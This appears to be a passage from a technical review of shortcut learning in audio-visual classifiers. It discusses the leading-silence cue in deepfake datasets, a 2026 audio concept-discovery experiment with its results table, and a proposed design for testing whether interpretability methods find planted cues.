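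Trimming every clip removes the cue, but only once someone knows about it. Smeu and colleagues propose training only on real clips, which doesn't require knowing the cue. Their model learns how sound and picture fit together in real videos and treats a poor fit as a sign of manipulation. It never sees a fake clip during training, so it can't learn what else the fake clips have in common. This doesn't rule out every shortcut, because a model that looks for anything unusual could still react to silence at the start of a clip if real clips almost never begin that way. Comparing sound with picture makes this less likely, and *DeepFake Doctor* also describes models that do so as insensitive to the silence.

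A method that looks for compact regions in the picture could not have found this cue, because the picture doesn't contain it. VTCD, for example, would find concepts for mouths and faces, and might rank them highly even for a detector that relied mostly on silence. Someone could apply the same idea to a spectrogram, an image of sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other, where the silence would be a compact strip at the left edge. But in a ten-second clip the strip would take up only 0.3% of the width, so a method that divides the clip into a dozen regions would probably merge it with the speech that follows.

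Other cues have no location. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) reports that file size is strongly associated with the real or fake label in the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge data, with a similar pattern in FakeAVCeleb. A network given only frames and sound doesn't receive the file size, but it might detect things that affect it, such as clip length or traces of compression. For cues like these, a simple classifier trained on file size, duration or volume is a better first check than a concept method.

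### Naming a cue in sound

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested whether their four-step method could identify an audio cue that was not specified in advance.

1. Mask 100-millisecond segments of a clip and estimate how much each one affects the classifier's answer.
2. Silence everything except the most important tenth of the clip, and have six audio-language models describe what remains.
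3. Have another language model condense the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts that set the class apart from the others.
4. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six models support.

Each of five target sounds had two classifiers, one trained on clips in which a second sound always accompanied the target and one trained on clips without the second sound. The table shows the classifiers trained with the second sound. Accuracy is the average for the target and for all other sounds.

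| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the second sound | Accuracy without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

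Four classifiers had learned their shortcuts, and the method clearly named three of those shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it found only "continuous sound", although the classifier depended on wind more than other classifiers depended on laughter or male speech. The method didn't list a clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use that shortcut.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their test would have missed some. They counted a clean classifier, meaning one without a shortcut, as a success if the target sound appeared among its concepts, whatever else was listed. The list for the clean applause classifier also included "beep" and "explosion", which could lead someone debugging the model to the wrong cue. They also seem to have generated the clean classifiers' explanations from clips without the second sound, so the method was unlikely to list it. The dog classifier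 is the better control because its clips did contain a second sound, a clock.

The first step would also have trouble with the silence at the start of deepfake clips. Masking the start of a fake clip with zeros leaves the silence in place, and masking a real clip the same way adds the cue. Bolaños and colleagues also tried masking with noise, which would remove the silence, but a language model asked to describe the sounds in a silent segment would have little to describe.

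### A fair test for video

A similar test for video could plant several cues in action clips. It would need both visible and less obvious cues, such as a logo in a corner, a slight tint over the whole picture, a slow camera pan and a short silence in the soundtrack.

1. **Train three groups of models on the same clips.** In the first group's data, the cue accompanies one action in, say, 95% of its clips. In the second group's data, it appears equally often with every action. The third group never sees it. Each group needs several models with different random starting points.
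2. **Vary the strength of the link.** *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this for images by adding a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures, in 17 steps, and training a model at each step. The same design would show how strong a cue has to be before a concept method finds it.
3. **Check what each model has learned** by adding the cue to clips of other actions, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A model may ignore a planted cue, as the dog classifier ignored the clock.
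4. **Have analysts rank the concepts blind.** They receive the models under code names, with clips that include the cue, and don't know which cues exist or how many models are faulty. For each model, they write down a fixed number of concepts they would reject.
5. **Count hits and false alarms** by rules set in advance, including how to score a vague answer such as "continuous sound".

The second group's data contains the cue, but the cue is useless for predicting the action. A method that flags the cue in these models is therefore detecting its presence rather than the model's use of it. Models trained without the cue are a weaker test for this mistake, since their features may not represent the cue at all.

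False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose analysts flag 14 of 20 faulty models (a 70% hit rate) and 6 of 20 normal ones (a 30% false-alarm rate). If 10 of every 100 models in practice have such a fault, the analysts would flag 7 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. Only about one in five warnings would be right, so reporting the hit rate alone would make the method look far more useful than it is.

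The five clean audio classifiers and the dog classifier would also have been too few to show that false alarms are rare, even if the scoring had counted all six. Even a method with a false-alarm rate of 40% would raise no alarm in six normal models about 5% of the time.

The audio experiment comes closest to this design, with matched models, a check of what they learned and a method that wasn't given the cue. Kowal and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues didn't plant cues in the training data in their work on video concepts. Attribution curves test whether a ranking of concepts predicts the effect of removing them, but not whether a person would find a fault by using the ranking.

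Planted cues are also simpler than many natural ones. Unlike gender in CelebA, a logo has clear edges and the experimenter can add it to any clip. A method that finds every logo could still miss a cue like gender. A video test should therefore include some natural faults that researchers already understand, such as the silence in FakeAVCeleb. Researchers can train the matched models for that fault on clips with the silence trimmed.
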